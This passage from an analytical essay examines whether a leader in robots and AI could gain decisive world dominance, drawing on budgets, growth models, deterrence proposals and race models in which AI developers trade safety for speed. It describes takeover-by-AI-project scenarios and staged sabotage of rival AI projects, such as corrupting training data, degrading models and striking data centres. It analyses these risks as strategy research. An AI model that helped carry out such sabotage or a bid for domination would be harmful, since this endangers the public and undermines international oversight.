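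Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer found that interest in such machines in the United States was mostly limited to private companies. They name Tesla, which is developing a humanoid called Optimus, and Figure AI, a start-up that has attracted large outside investments. Unitree, a Chinese rival, shipped 5,500 humanoids in 2025 and set out in August 2026 to raise 6.1 billion yuan (about $900 million) on the Shanghai stock market. By then another Chinese company, AgiBot, had overtaken Unitree.

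### What the robots can do

In March 2025, a team of humanoids made by UBTech lifted boxes, assembled parts and checked quality at a car factory owned by the Chinese company Zeekr. Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer call this the first publicly known case of humanoids working as a coordinated team in a complex industrial setting. An AI model based on DeepSeek R1, a Chinese language model, did the robots' reasoning. UBTech has since shown a robot that changes its own batteries, so it could in principle work through the night without help.

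To have general AI direct a robot, engineers usually take a large language model, which can already follow instructions and break a task into steps, and add parts that interpret camera images and control movement. Robots built this way fit the definition of AI-directed robots, at least for some tasks, but most of the five million machines in the official statistics probably don't. Factories were using robot arms to repeat the same weld long before language models existed, and such an arm doesn't need general AI.

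A robot's human shape isn't much of a guide to what it can do, either. Many humanoids can do only one narrow job, such as sitting at a reception desk and waving at visitors. Humanoids at a Beijing trade show in August 2026 sorted smartphones on a conveyor belt, and leading makers were using others on trial factory lines. Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer concluded in late 2025 that neither China nor the West had fully autonomous machines that keep updating their picture of the world as they work.

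Humanoid robots have advanced faster in athletics than in useful work. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in August 2026, some robots ran the 100 metres faster than Usain Bolt, while others fell over. A Reuters investigation, carried in AsiaOne's *From dance floor to war* (2026), found that humanoids still use a lot of energy and become unreliable outside controlled demonstrations. A machine economy needs fast runners less than it needs robots that can do jobs like repairing a smelter at night in the rain, which the Games did not test.

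### What armies are buying

The best evidence of machines doing dangerous work at scale comes from Ukraine. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told 80,000 Hours in October 2025 that there were "certainly tens of thousands of drones on the front lines". People steered most of them remotely, and the drones hardly coordinated with one another. Some drones already use AI to navigate and find targets, and ground robots carry supplies and evacuate the wounded. Scharre thinks the larger change would come if 10,000 drones could coordinate an attack among themselves, which he expects to take decades.

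Cheap machines have nonetheless changed the fighting. Scharre told Rodriguez that Ukraine had neutralised Russia's Black Sea fleet with explosive drone boats that cost a few tens of millions of dollars, sinking or damaging warships worth hundreds of millions. He also thinks drones help explain why the front lines barely move, since neither side can gather troops for an assault without the other seeing them. Militaries watching this war have good reason to want drones quickly, whether or not robots could build an economy.

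China's army has been studying it too. Two days after the Games, its official newspaper, the *PLA Daily*, urged researchers to move the latest technology from laboratories to training grounds for robotic "combatants" faster. Reuters reviewed more than 100 records, including procurement notices, patents and studies, and found that military institutions were testing humanoids against battlefield requirements and trying to buy robots and the means to train them. Researchers at the army's leading university modelled an attack on an occupied building by soldiers and six robots, using equipment they thought could be ready in five to ten years. Reuters found no sign that any operational unit had an armed humanoid.

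The US Army has a humanoid competition of its own, with at most $1.25 million for follow-on contracts. The Pentagon is far more interested in drones. The Department of War's (the Pentagon's new name) *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) includes $53.6 billion for "drone dominance" and $20.6 billion for other autonomous and remotely operated systems. Together, these are about 5% of the $1.5 trillion request. The previous year's request included $13.4 billion for autonomous systems and $3.1 billion for defences against drones, according to DefenseScoop's *Billions for new uncrewed systems and drone-killing tech*.

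The increase is large, though some headlines exaggerated it. One small office's budget would rise from $225.9 million to about $54 billion, which Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) called apparently the biggest one-year rise for any defence programme or office. But a Pentagon official told Task & Purpose, a military news site, that the new figure also consolidates existing work on unmanned systems. Oliverio's *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (2026) reports that the $53.6 billion includes about $16.9 billion to buy unmanned systems, $14.4 billion to counter the enemy's, and $13.5 billion to supply troops under threat. Only $4.5 billion is for "collaborative autonomy", the part that sounds most like AI in charge of machines.

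In October 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also asked for roughly $50 billion in one-time funding to expand the Pentagon's stock of autonomous weapons from thousands to millions. It is unclear how much this overlaps with the earlier request. A new Autonomous Warfare Command, meant to get such weapons to troops faster, is due to open in October 2027 if Congress passes the necessary laws.

Congress has been much less enthusiastic about the money. The one-time funds would have to come through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority. Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, said the full $350 billion reconciliation bill was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). *Defense, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of the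 Senate bill, lists $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them, compared with $47.2 billion for munitions and $14 billion for the F-35 fighter, though the accounts of the individual services include some further drone money.

### The reasons officials give

Most of the reasons Chinese planners give for wanting robots have little to do with war. A 2024 report from a research institute under China's industry ministry, summarised by Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer, presents embodied AI as a way to raise productivity in a slowing economy and to cope with an ageing population. Robots could do jobs that people avoid because of heat or danger, and help look after old people. The International Federation of Robotics expects labour shortages to keep Chinese demand growing.

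China also has strategic reasons to build robots. The *PLA Daily* has described machines that could make their own decisions in battle and so keep fighting when an enemy jams their radio links. Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer think China could gain trade leverage if other countries came to depend on Chinese robots for physical work as they now depend on Chinese solar panels. According to the institute's report, learning from the physical world could also help China develop AI with the full range of human abilities. None of this amounts to a plan for a self-expanding robot economy. The export aim is some evidence against such a plan, since a country that expected its robot workforce to overpower everyone else would have a reason to keep the robots at home.

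American defence officials talk much more openly about domination. The budget request promises "military dominance for decades to come", and *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth used almost the same words when he announced the new command. This language doesn't by itself show that they are seeking a decisive advantage through robots. The budget request uses similar language about the sea and space, and no official quoted in these accounts claims that drones would let the United States impose its will on all its rivals combined. Hegseth concluded from Ukraine that forces need to adapt quickly, and he said no single type of drone wins wars.

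The Pentagon also cites jobs, saying that its spending on new equipment of all kinds, $756.8 billion in the request, would create hundreds of thousands of them. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* gives a more traditional reason, that the money is needed to deter China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Ageing and labour shortages, which are prominent in China, play no visible part in the American military case.

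### Which kind of race this is

In ordinary industrial competition, whoever falls behind loses sales, jobs and perhaps a whole industry. The threat of such losses can make companies hurry, so this can be a race in the broad sense. In a military arms race, two countries each build up their forces because the other is doing so. A race for decisive advantage has even higher stakes, because each side believes that coming second could leave it permanently at the winner's mercy. Kokotajlo's argument relies on this belief.

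In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Scharre argues that the United States and China are not in an arms race over AI. He uses a definition by the political scientist Michael Wallace, which requires military spending to grow abnormally fast in both countries at once because of their rivalry, not for domestic reasons. Normal growth was about 4–5% a year after inflation, while growth in an arms race was above 10%, sometimes as high as 25%. AI fell well short of that. Bloomberg analysts found $5 billion of AI research in the Pentagon's 2020 budget, or 0.7% of the total.

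Scharre repeated the point in his 2025 interview, citing a figure of about 1%, also from Bloomberg's count. "That's not an arms race," he said. "That's not even a priority." He thinks the United States and China are in an adoption competition, in which each tries to find good uses for technology that both can get. Leading American AI labs may be six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, but he estimates that the American military is at least five years behind the labs, and perhaps ten. So a one-year lead matters much less than learning to use what is already available, just as armies gained more from working out how to use tanks than from having them first.

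The 2027 request poses a problem for Wallace's spending argument, because it would raise the whole defence budget by 42%, far above his threshold, and increase the money for drones several times over. But Rogers thinks $350 billion of the request will not pass. Without that money, the request comes to about $1.15 trillion, only about 9% more than this year before inflation. Senators want to restore some of the difference, so the final increase could be above or below Wallace's threshold. Some of the increase would also be unrelated to China, since Rogers said that any smaller bill would have to cover the shortfall that operations in Venezuela and Iran had left in the defence budget. The Senate committee notes that its bill would keep defence at 3.22% of national income, well below the Cold War average.

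Drone spending is also not the same as AI spending. The $74 billion includes remotely piloted drones with no general AI in them, and guns for shooting drones down. The $4.5 billion for collaborative autonomy is 0.3% of the request. Other parts of the budget will include AI too, so Scharre's 1% may well be out of date, but the new figures don't show that AI has become the Pentagon's main expense. Wallace's definition also requires two countries, and Chinese humanoid sales and research papers are not evidence that China's military budget is growing abnormally fast in response.

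Scharre doesn't think this makes the competition safe. He describes it as a *security dilemma*, in which the steps one country takes to protect itself make others less secure, so they respond in kind. He worries most about speed. If one side's machines decide faster than people can, the other side may feel forced to remove people from its own decisions, even if it distrusts its machines. Such a contest could become dangerous while AI was still a small part of defence spending.

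People who see a strategic race mostly rely on evidence other than budget shares. Shulman pointed to export controls on chips and to chip subsidies, which a government might use to keep a rival from a technology it thinks will matter enormously later. Spending on military AI would be a poor measure of such a race, because private companies do most of the work. Kokotajlo's forecast also puts the robot build-up after AI companies have automated their own research. If he is right, there should be few signs of a robot race in 2026, and the pressure would come once superintelligent advisers explained the stakes to leaders.

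Scharre's reasoning could fail in that situation. A one-year lead matters little if armies take five years to adopt anything, but it could matter a great deal if the company with the best AI used it to run factories directly, without waiting for a ministry to learn how. Scharre thinks it "kind of bonkers" to doubt that very advanced AI could transform society within a few decades, but he objects that people who write about it tend to skip the physical constraints and go straight to robot factories. Binder's calculations partly answer that objection, but only for robots that don't exist yet.

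The evidence for late 2026 therefore fits industrial competition best, with heavy state support in China and mostly private money in the United States. There is also a military competition over drones, which the war in Ukraine has made urgent and which could grow into an arms race if Congress funded what Hegseth wants. There is little sign so far of a race to build a robot economy for decisive advantage. That is unsurprising given Scharre's account of Washington. He found that officials there were determined to stay ahead of China in AI, but that "superintelligence" was "a bit of a dirty word" and many of them still treated the idea as science fiction. He added that they had reacted to drone swarms in much the same way fifteen years earlier, but now take them seriously.

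## Whether going first would give a decisive advantage

The owner of the first robot economy would dominate the world only if it got so far ahead that rivals could no longer stop it, and did so before they tried.

By the usual standard, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set in 2014, an actor has a "decisive strategic advantage" if its technology and other strengths are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, 2025). Many large leads fall short of that. OpenAI's *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) notes that in 2016 the United States spent over seven times as much on defence research as all the other members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, combined. This did not let it make North Korea give up its nuclear weapons. The American monopoly on atomic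 bombs after 1945 was temporary. The Dutch company ASML dominates the market for the machines that print the most advanced chips, but this has not given the Netherlands control over other countries.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) divides military superiority into two levels. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its opponents in most conflicts but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could neutralise those weapons too, and only this level of superiority would be decisive in Bostrom's sense.

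### What a head start is worth

Suppose two countries of equal size build the same kind of robot economy, but one starts earlier. When the follower starts, the leader's output is larger by a factor of

$$2^{h/d}$$

where $h$ is the head start and $d$ is the doubling time. The doubling time matters as much as the head start:

| Head start | Output doubles every two years | Every year | Every three months |
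|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 1.2 to 1 | 1.4 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| One year | 1.4 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 16 to 1 |
| Two years | 2 to 1 | 4 to 1 | 256 to 1 |

If both countries then grow at the same rate, the ratio stays the same. Davidson, Hadshar and Binder mostly expect the first doublings to take a year or two. Scharre estimates that the United States leads China in AI by six to twelve months, and a lead of that length would at first produce a ratio of 2 to 1 or less. A ratio of 16 to 1 would require much faster growth, which these forecasters expect only later, if at all.

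The leader does better if everyone else fails to start. Take a country with a quarter of world output that doubles its economy every year, while the rest of the world grows by 3% a year. It draws level with all the others combined when

$$0.25 \times 2^t = 0.75 \times 1.03^t$$

which gives $t \approx 1.66$ years, or about 20 months. After five years it would have 90% of world output. With a two-year doubling time it would need about three and a half years to reach half.

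Real economies would start more slowly, because only part of a country's industry makes machines. In Binder's model of the transition, energy output takes 4.3 years to double and 2.3 years to double again. A country that grew like that would need about six years to pass half of world output, and rivals would be unlikely to do nothing for that long. If the rest of the world also began doubling yearly after one year, the leader in the original example would level off at 39% of world output. If doublings took three months instead, the same one-year head start would take it to 84%.

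None of these figures accounts for trade, copying, sabotage or war. They also don't distinguish between kinds of output, so a dollar of haircuts counts as much as a dollar of drones.

### Outgrowing everyone peacefully

Forethought, a research organisation, asked whether the leading country could reach a decisive advantage through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone or breaking any international norms. Tom Davidson, who wrote the essay, starts from growth that speeds up as an economy gets larger, because a larger economy can build more machine workers and do more research. He illustrates this with the curve

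$$Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{1 - kY_0t}$$

where $Y_0$ is the starting output and $k$ sets the pace. Here a lead widens even if both countries follow the same rule. If one country starts out twice as large as another, it is three times as large by the time its own output has doubled, and six times as large by the time its output has grown fivefold. The formula eventually gives infinite output, so it can only describe a limited period.

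Trade weakens this argument considerably. Countries that trade freely tend to grow as one economy, so the larger trading bloc pulls ahead, regardless of which member is largest. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if it tried to grow alone, other countries could trade with one another and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to gain a decisive advantage this way.

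He thinks an AI leader might reach that point. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he calculates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. (This works only if the eightfold rise applies to the ratio of American output to everyone else's, which would go from 1:3 to 8:3, because eight times the current American share of a quarter would be more than the whole world's output.) The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

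No country can make everything it needs, however. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade might cut output everywhere to a third of its previous level. A leader with more than half of the world economy would still have more than half afterwards, and if its economy doubled every year or faster, it would soon make up the loss. It could also separate from the others gradually, or threaten to separate to get better terms. The claim that the leader would keep its majority depends heavily on the assumption that losses are equal. A leader that lost its only source of chip-making machines might suffer much more, or much less, than a country that lost access to the leader's software, depending on the stocks and substitutes each had.

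A bloc might also hesitate to set a precedent. If 51 people out of 100 can band together and leave the other 49 behind, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the other 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology might overcome this fear, and a single country would have a government to prevent such splits.

A country could keep its lead for good by claiming resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured most of the rest would be very hard to catch. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists options on Earth, including solar farms on the high seas, early deals for minerals and power sites, and patents filed on an enormous scale. Other countries could anticipate these moves, and Davidson leaves open whether a country with 60% of world output could take much more than 60% of the new resources.

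A single company would face a much harder task. In Davidson's example, it acquires $1 trillion of factories and equipment, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. To overtake the world in nine months, before a competitor matched its AI, the company would have to double its capital every month. At one doubling a year, it would have only $1.7 trillion after nine months. Davidson originally thought such speed was unlikely. He later added that he finds it more plausible if AI has already improved itself far beyond human level before the building starts.

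### How fast rivals could copy

Davidson is most troubled by the objection that followers can copy the leader. Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades partly because they could adopt technology that others had already invented. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model with training techniques from American companies. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, it published a graph of how performance rose with computing power, and Davidson thinks this alone made such systems much easier to reproduce. Competitors who can buy a robot can also take it apart to copy its design.

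Ordinary business would spread the technology even without theft. AI systems that can plan and design are most valuable when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, and most of the world's factories are outside the United States. Davidson expects American AI companies to compete to sell their systems to manufacturers in countries such as Germany. The AI would teach German workers to build robots in local plants, and those robots would build the next generation there. The US government could ban such sales, but the companies would lose a lot of revenue, and Chinese competitors might take their customers.

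Davidson debated this with a co-author of *AI 2027* in the comments on his essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, on the forum LessWrong. The co-author argued that copying happens at human speed. If a country's AI makes technical progress a hundred times faster than normal, foreign engineers will still need months or years to reverse-engineer its products, which will be obsolete by then. The co-author added that spying would get harder too, since few humans would know any secrets worth stealing.

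Davidson answered that a copier has clues that an inventor lacks, so if AI makes inventing a hundred times faster, it should speed up copying at least as much. But he was assuming that the German followers had good AI of their own or could rent it, while his critic assumed they had none that could compete. Davidson granted that, in a very fast software take-off, a six-month lead might give the leader a thousand times as many AI researchers, each much smarter and thinking four times faster, and that a follower using the older AI could plausibly fail to catch up in time.

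They still disagreed about whether followers could then catch up. Davidson pointed out that once software progress slows down, followers will have AI about as good as the leader's, and they can catch up if the industrial build-up still has years to run. His critic expected the software progress and the build-up to overlap, so that by the time a follower had good AI, the leader would already own more than half of the capital that mattered. On that view, even Israel could outgrow the world with a six-month lead, provided nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. Davidson replied that this would require factories and equipment to double in less than three months, very soon after the software take-off. In most published estimates, the first doublings take several times longer than that, so on current evidence his argument is stronger, at least for a six-month lead.

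He also asked why the winner would be a country. ASML and the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC have things that an AI company needs and could hold out for a large share of the profits, and Germany could tax factories on its own soil. His critic thought a company with superintelligence could hack ASML, buy it, or hire away its suppliers, and noted that European colonisers had built many railways and factories on other people's land. Davidson agreed that the comparison was chilling. It also involves force, which this route to dominance was supposed to avoid.

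### Losing the software race and winning the industrial one

Forethought has suggested that an authoritarian state that came second in AI could still lead in robots if it could build faster than its rivals. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives two reasons why it might. Such states can make their people consume less and invest more, and they may be more willing to ignore environmental rules.

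A country that starts later could overtake the first by investing more of its output. Binder's economy doubles in 1.2 years if it reinvests everything, with factories running day and night, and in 2.2 years if about half of output goes to consumption. If one country starts first and consumes half its output, an equally large country that starts a year later and reinvests everything would catch up 2.2 years after the first one started, then pull ahead. No government could cut consumption to nothing, but a smaller difference in saving would also help the latecomer catch up over a longer period.

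There is some historical support for the idea. *Regimes and industrialization*, a statistical study of most of the world's countries over 200 years, found that industrialisation is one of the few areas where autocracies may have a significant advantage over democracies. It argues that autocrats are more likely to build a development model around heavy industry because their bases of support, security worries and policy tools differ from those of democratic leaders. But an advantage in heavy industry doesn't guarantee lasting dominance. The Soviet Union built steel mills and power stations very quickly but fell behind in computers and consumer goods.

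A latecomer would also need AI good enough to run its factories. If the software leader stopped selling its systems and guarded them well, a lead of months in software might become a longer lead in robots. China would otherwise start from a strong position, since its factories already install about nine times as many robots each year as American factories.

### From output to power

Even a country with most of the world's output would have to turn it into the ability to compel others. Forethought suggests that having twice a rival's output could mean a technological lead of thirty years, enough for military dominance. Countries have recently taken about thirty years to double their output, so the rival would need about that long to reach the larger country's current output. But output can grow without better technology. Binder's robot economy can double by building more of the same factories,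 which could make more tanks of an existing design without producing a new kind of weapon. The United States still cannot disarm Russia, even though the American economy is many times larger.

Davidson's critic made a better argument, based on research speed. He thinks a lead of 20 years in military technology, or 40 at most, would have let a small country beat a large one at almost any time in the past century. If AI made progress a hundred times faster, a six-month lead would equal fifty years of progress at the old rate. This would require AI to speed up weapons research and testing by the same factor, which is a stronger assumption than a fast-growing robot economy.

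Nuclear weapons make a decisive advantage harder to gain, because a follower doesn't have to match the leader's army if a few of its warheads would survive any attack. Hendrycks and colleagues describe ways AI might remove that protection, including sensors that make the oceans "transparent" to submarine hunters, methods of finding every mobile missile launcher, and defences that shoot down any remaining missiles. They also point out that the American Strategic Defense Initiative spent heavily on missile defence during the Cold War but failed to build an impermeable shield.

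Pruet and colleagues consider the hard-to-find submarines that three NATO countries and Russia rely on. Researchers already use AI to detect the faint magnetic traces of metal hulls, and better superconductors would make the sensors more practical. If AI sped up progress in undersea sensing tenfold from 2030, the field would make a century of normal progress by 2040, before the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines went on its first patrol. Pruet and colleagues offer this scenario as an illustration rather than a prediction, and they report no confirmed breakthrough in superconductors.

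A robot economy could make millions of sensors and interceptors once someone had invented ones that worked, but it could not guarantee the invention. Its owner would also have to be nearly sure of finding every submarine, since a single submarine can carry enough warheads to destroy many cities. Rivals with growing industries could also build more warheads and decoys.

Militaries also need time to turn what factories produce into usable forces. Pruet and colleagues interviewed national security leaders, who often named adoption as the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told them that the effect of AI on a military depends mainly on how well the military absorbs it. If both sides need five years to absorb new weapons, the leader keeps the same lead, but the follower gets five years' warning. Robot armies that need no soldiers could shorten the delay if generals and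 politicians trusted them.

Dependence on foreign supplies gives rivals another way to pressure the leader. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note its publisher describes as work in progress, argues that after a fast, sustained and concentrated take-off, the first AI project could become a de facto world government, perhaps disarming other powers without bloodshed. It also says other countries might prevent this by threatening war, or by withholding parts needed to make chips until the leader shared its AI. A group of allied governments that included the whole chip supply chain would be harder to pressure this way.

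A leader could try to end such dependence through invention. In the early twentieth century, German chemists developed the Haber-Bosch process, which let the country make explosives without imported saltpetre. Germany could then keep fighting the First World War under blockade, but it still lost.

### Attacking the leader before its lead matures

Rivals who expected to be helpless in three years would have to consider acting this year. AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI, base a strategy on this incentive. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If any state tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would disable the project, and because every state would expect this, none would try.

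The attacks would escalate in stages. Spies would first read a developer's messages to find targets. Insiders or hackers would then quietly corrupt training data, damage the model or make chips fail more often, and the developer might blame ordinary bugs. If that wasn't enough, a state could openly hack a data centre's cooling or power supply, then bomb the building, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Building a data centre underground to protect it would take three to five times as long as building a normal one, and wouldn't keep out hackers or disloyal staff.

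Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage already deters the major AI powers from seeking a decisive advantage, though keeping this deterrence stable would take work. They want states to tell one another what would provoke an attack, put data centres far from cities, and accept inspections so that rivals don't attack data centres that are only running harmless chatbots. If the scheme worked, a bid for decisive advantage would be stopped before it succeeded.

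Critics doubt that deterrence would work. In the AI Frontiers commentary *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold objects that states would have to see how close their rivals were to superintelligence, which is harder than the proposal suggests. A breakthrough in training methods would not produce heat or require new buildings that rivals could detect. Pruet and colleagues likewise warn that important advances could happen inside a small data centre and be almost impossible to detect from outside. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, also rejects the claim, based on a comparison with nuclear deterrence, that the result would be stable. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend the basic premise that no superpower would do nothing while a rival's lead became insurmountable.

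The historical examples in the original paper only weakly support that premise. Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed nuclear strikes to stop the Soviet Union's rise, and American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Both countries developed nuclear weapons without being attacked.

Rivals would be more tempted to attack if the leader pulled ahead quickly. Pruet and colleagues compare a case in which AI's benefits arrive gradually with one in which they arrive abruptly. A weaker country facing gradual change would lose more by attacking than by waiting, but one facing sudden domination might prefer even a war with heavy losses. A robot economy that doubled every two years would look more like the gradual case, and its slow growth would both make the leader less dominant and give rivals less reason to attack.

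Satellites can watch new mines, power stations and factories but not an algorithm, so Arnold's objection is weaker against a robot build-up. There would be far more of these sites than there are large data centres, though, and an attacker would have to destroy many of them or cut off the computing that ran them. The leader might also be the one to attack. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes how a leading power that expects to be overtaken may go to war while it is still stronger. The software leader in the previous scenario would be in that position if it saw a rival's factories multiplying.

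### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* predicts that superintelligence will give a decisive military advantage, "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". But the United States could not impose its will on the Soviet Union even when it alone had nuclear weapons, between its first atomic test in July 1945 and the first Soviet test in August 1949. During those years, the Soviets rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy, backed a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia and blockaded West Berlin for almost a year. President Truman responded to the blockade with an airlift.

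One reason was that the Americans had only about ten bombs in 1946. They had around 200 by 1949, so the stockpile doubled about every eight months, faster than the first doublings in most robot forecasts, but it was still not large when the monopoly ended. Soviet troops could also have overrun much of western Europe in reply to an attack, and few American leaders wanted another war. Copying shortened the monopoly. The physicist Klaus Fuchs and other spies passed on details of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb closely followed its design.

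This counts against the idea that a four-year technological monopoly automatically brings dominance. It is weaker evidence about a leader willing to use its weapons, since nobody knows what a government that took Russell's advice could have forced Moscow to accept. Robots also differ from atomic bombs in that they could build more of themselves and do other work, such as mining. If a robot economy doubled every year for four years, it would have a 16 to 1 lead over an initially equal rival that hadn't started, across the whole range of manufactured goods.

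### Britain's early industrial lead

Britain is a closer parallel, because its lead was in production itself. The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated that it had about a fifth of the world's manufacturing in 1860, with around 2% of the world's people. That lead greatly helped it build an empire, and steam-powered gunboats helped defeat China in the First Opium War. But Britain could never dictate to the other great powers of Europe combined, and it fought Russia in the Crimea alongside France. By 1900 the United States had a larger share of world manufacturing than Britain.

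Slow growth explains some of this. At roughly 2% a year, Britain's economy took about 35 years to double, so even a fifty-year head start would have put it ahead by less than a factor of three. A country whose robot economy doubled every year would gain as much from a head start of about seventeen months. Britain's ban on exporting machinery, which smugglers evaded for decades, didn't preserve its lead either.

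The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries gain most by spreading technologies with many uses through their whole economies, whoever invented them. Many historians have instead explained the rise of great powers by their control of new industries, such as cotton in Britain's case. Ding points to Britain's many mechanics, who could put iron machinery to work in one trade after another. Later in the nineteenth century Germany led in chemistry, but the United States pulled ahead by training large numbers of mechanical engineers and spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts across its industries. In the 1980s Japan took the lead in several electronics industries but did not overtake the United States, which put computers to use more widely.

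In Ding's account, spreading a new technology through an economy takes decades, largely because a country has to train so many ordinary engineers. If he is right about robots, being the first to build a machine that can do any factory job would matter less than having the electricians, standards and suppliers to put it in every factory. AI could weaken his argument by doing the engineers' work itself, or by coaching untrained people through it, as Kokotajlo expects. The country that invented the robots could then spread them much faster than Britain or the United States spread earlier technologies. It would still need factories to put them in, and China has more factories than any other country.

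## When a race makes it rational to cut safety

Developers may cut safety because they are careless or don't believe the danger is real. The third premise also covers developers who know the danger and want to avoid it, but could still decide that falling behind is worse. Economists and political scientists have studied this choice with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Most of their models are about the first very powerful AI and don't include robots. The models still apply to a robot build-up if checking the AI that runs the robots takes time that a rival could use to get ahead.

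### Two teams and a small lead

Carl Shulman worked on one of the earliest of these models, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a decade before he described the robot build-up to Patel. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability $c$ and picks a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is $c - s$, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability $s$ and causes a disaster for everyone with probability $1 - s$.

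Each team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at $1 - e$, where $e$ is its *enmity* towards the rival. A team with enmity 0 values a rival's safe victory as much as its own, while a team with enmity 1 thinks it is as bad as a disaster. Hatred can make enmity high, but Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, point out that it can also be high because the technology would give the winner so much power. States that expect the first robot economy to dominate the world would therefore have high enmity even if they had been on good terms before.

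Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by $\Delta$. If the leader picks safety $s$, the follower can let it win, which is worth $s(1 - e)$ to the follower. It can also win by cutting its own safety to just below $s - \Delta$, which is worth about $s - \Delta$. Cutting is the better choice when

$$s - \Delta > s(1 - e), \quad \text{that is, when} \quad s > \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

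So the highest safety level at which the leader still wins is $\Delta / e$, its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Taking more precautions would lose it the race, and taking fewer would add risk for no benefit. With a lead of 0.2, the chance of disaster is 80% at enmity 1, 60% at enmity 0.5 and zero at enmity 0.2.

At enmity 0.5, the leader settles on a safety level of 0.4 and the follower on 0.2. Their scores are then equal, and the leader wins the tie. Both would do better if they both took full precautions, which would raise the leader's expected payoff from 0.4 to 1 and the follower's from 0.2 to 0.5. But if the leader alone became more careful, the follower would win. This is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that neither side can do better by changing only its own choice.

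A lead of 0.2 means that the leader could take a fifth of full precautions and still tie with a rival that took none. Nobody has measured real leads on that scale, so the percentages are not forecasts. The useful result is that halving the enmity improves safety as much as doubling the lead.

### More teams and more information

The closest rival is usually nearer when there are more teams. If capabilities are spread evenly over some range, the average gap between the best two is a third of the range with two teams and a sixth with five. The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these average chances of disaster for enmity 1 and capabilities between 0 and 2:

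| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information about teams' capabilities made the race more dangerous. A team that doesn't know any team's capability, including its own, can't tell whether cutting safety would change the result, so it has less reason to try. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, so the winner is careless only if every team is weak. When everyone's capability is public, two strong teams with similar capability are enough to cause a dangerous race. But public information can be safer than private information if enmity is low and skipping precautions helps a team advance much further.

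Economists have since reached a similar result about the number of competitors. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they all race even though each expects reaching human-level AI to leave it worse off on average.

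The spread of robot technology therefore has both a benefit and a drawback. If American companies sold their systems to German manufacturers, as Davidson expects, any one country would be less likely to gain a decisive advantage, so enmity should fall. But there would also be more competitors with a reason to hurry.

### Luck and shared danger

In the first model the highest score always wins. Real research involves luck, so Emery-Xu and colleagues add a number $m$ for how *decisive* a lead is. A team that is ahead by $k$, after subtracting the cost of its precautions, wins with probability

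$$\frac{1}{1 + \exp(-mk)}$$

A team with a lead of 0.2 wins 55% of races when $m$ is 1 and 88% when it is 10. When a small lead hardly affects who wins, teams gain little by giving up safety to get one, so more decisive races are usually more dangerous. Luck also changes how information affects safety. In simulations with enmity 0.9, public knowledge of everyone's capability was more dangerous than private knowledge only when $m$ was above about 6. Below that, it was safer, because weak teams could see that they were far behind and had little reason to take risks.

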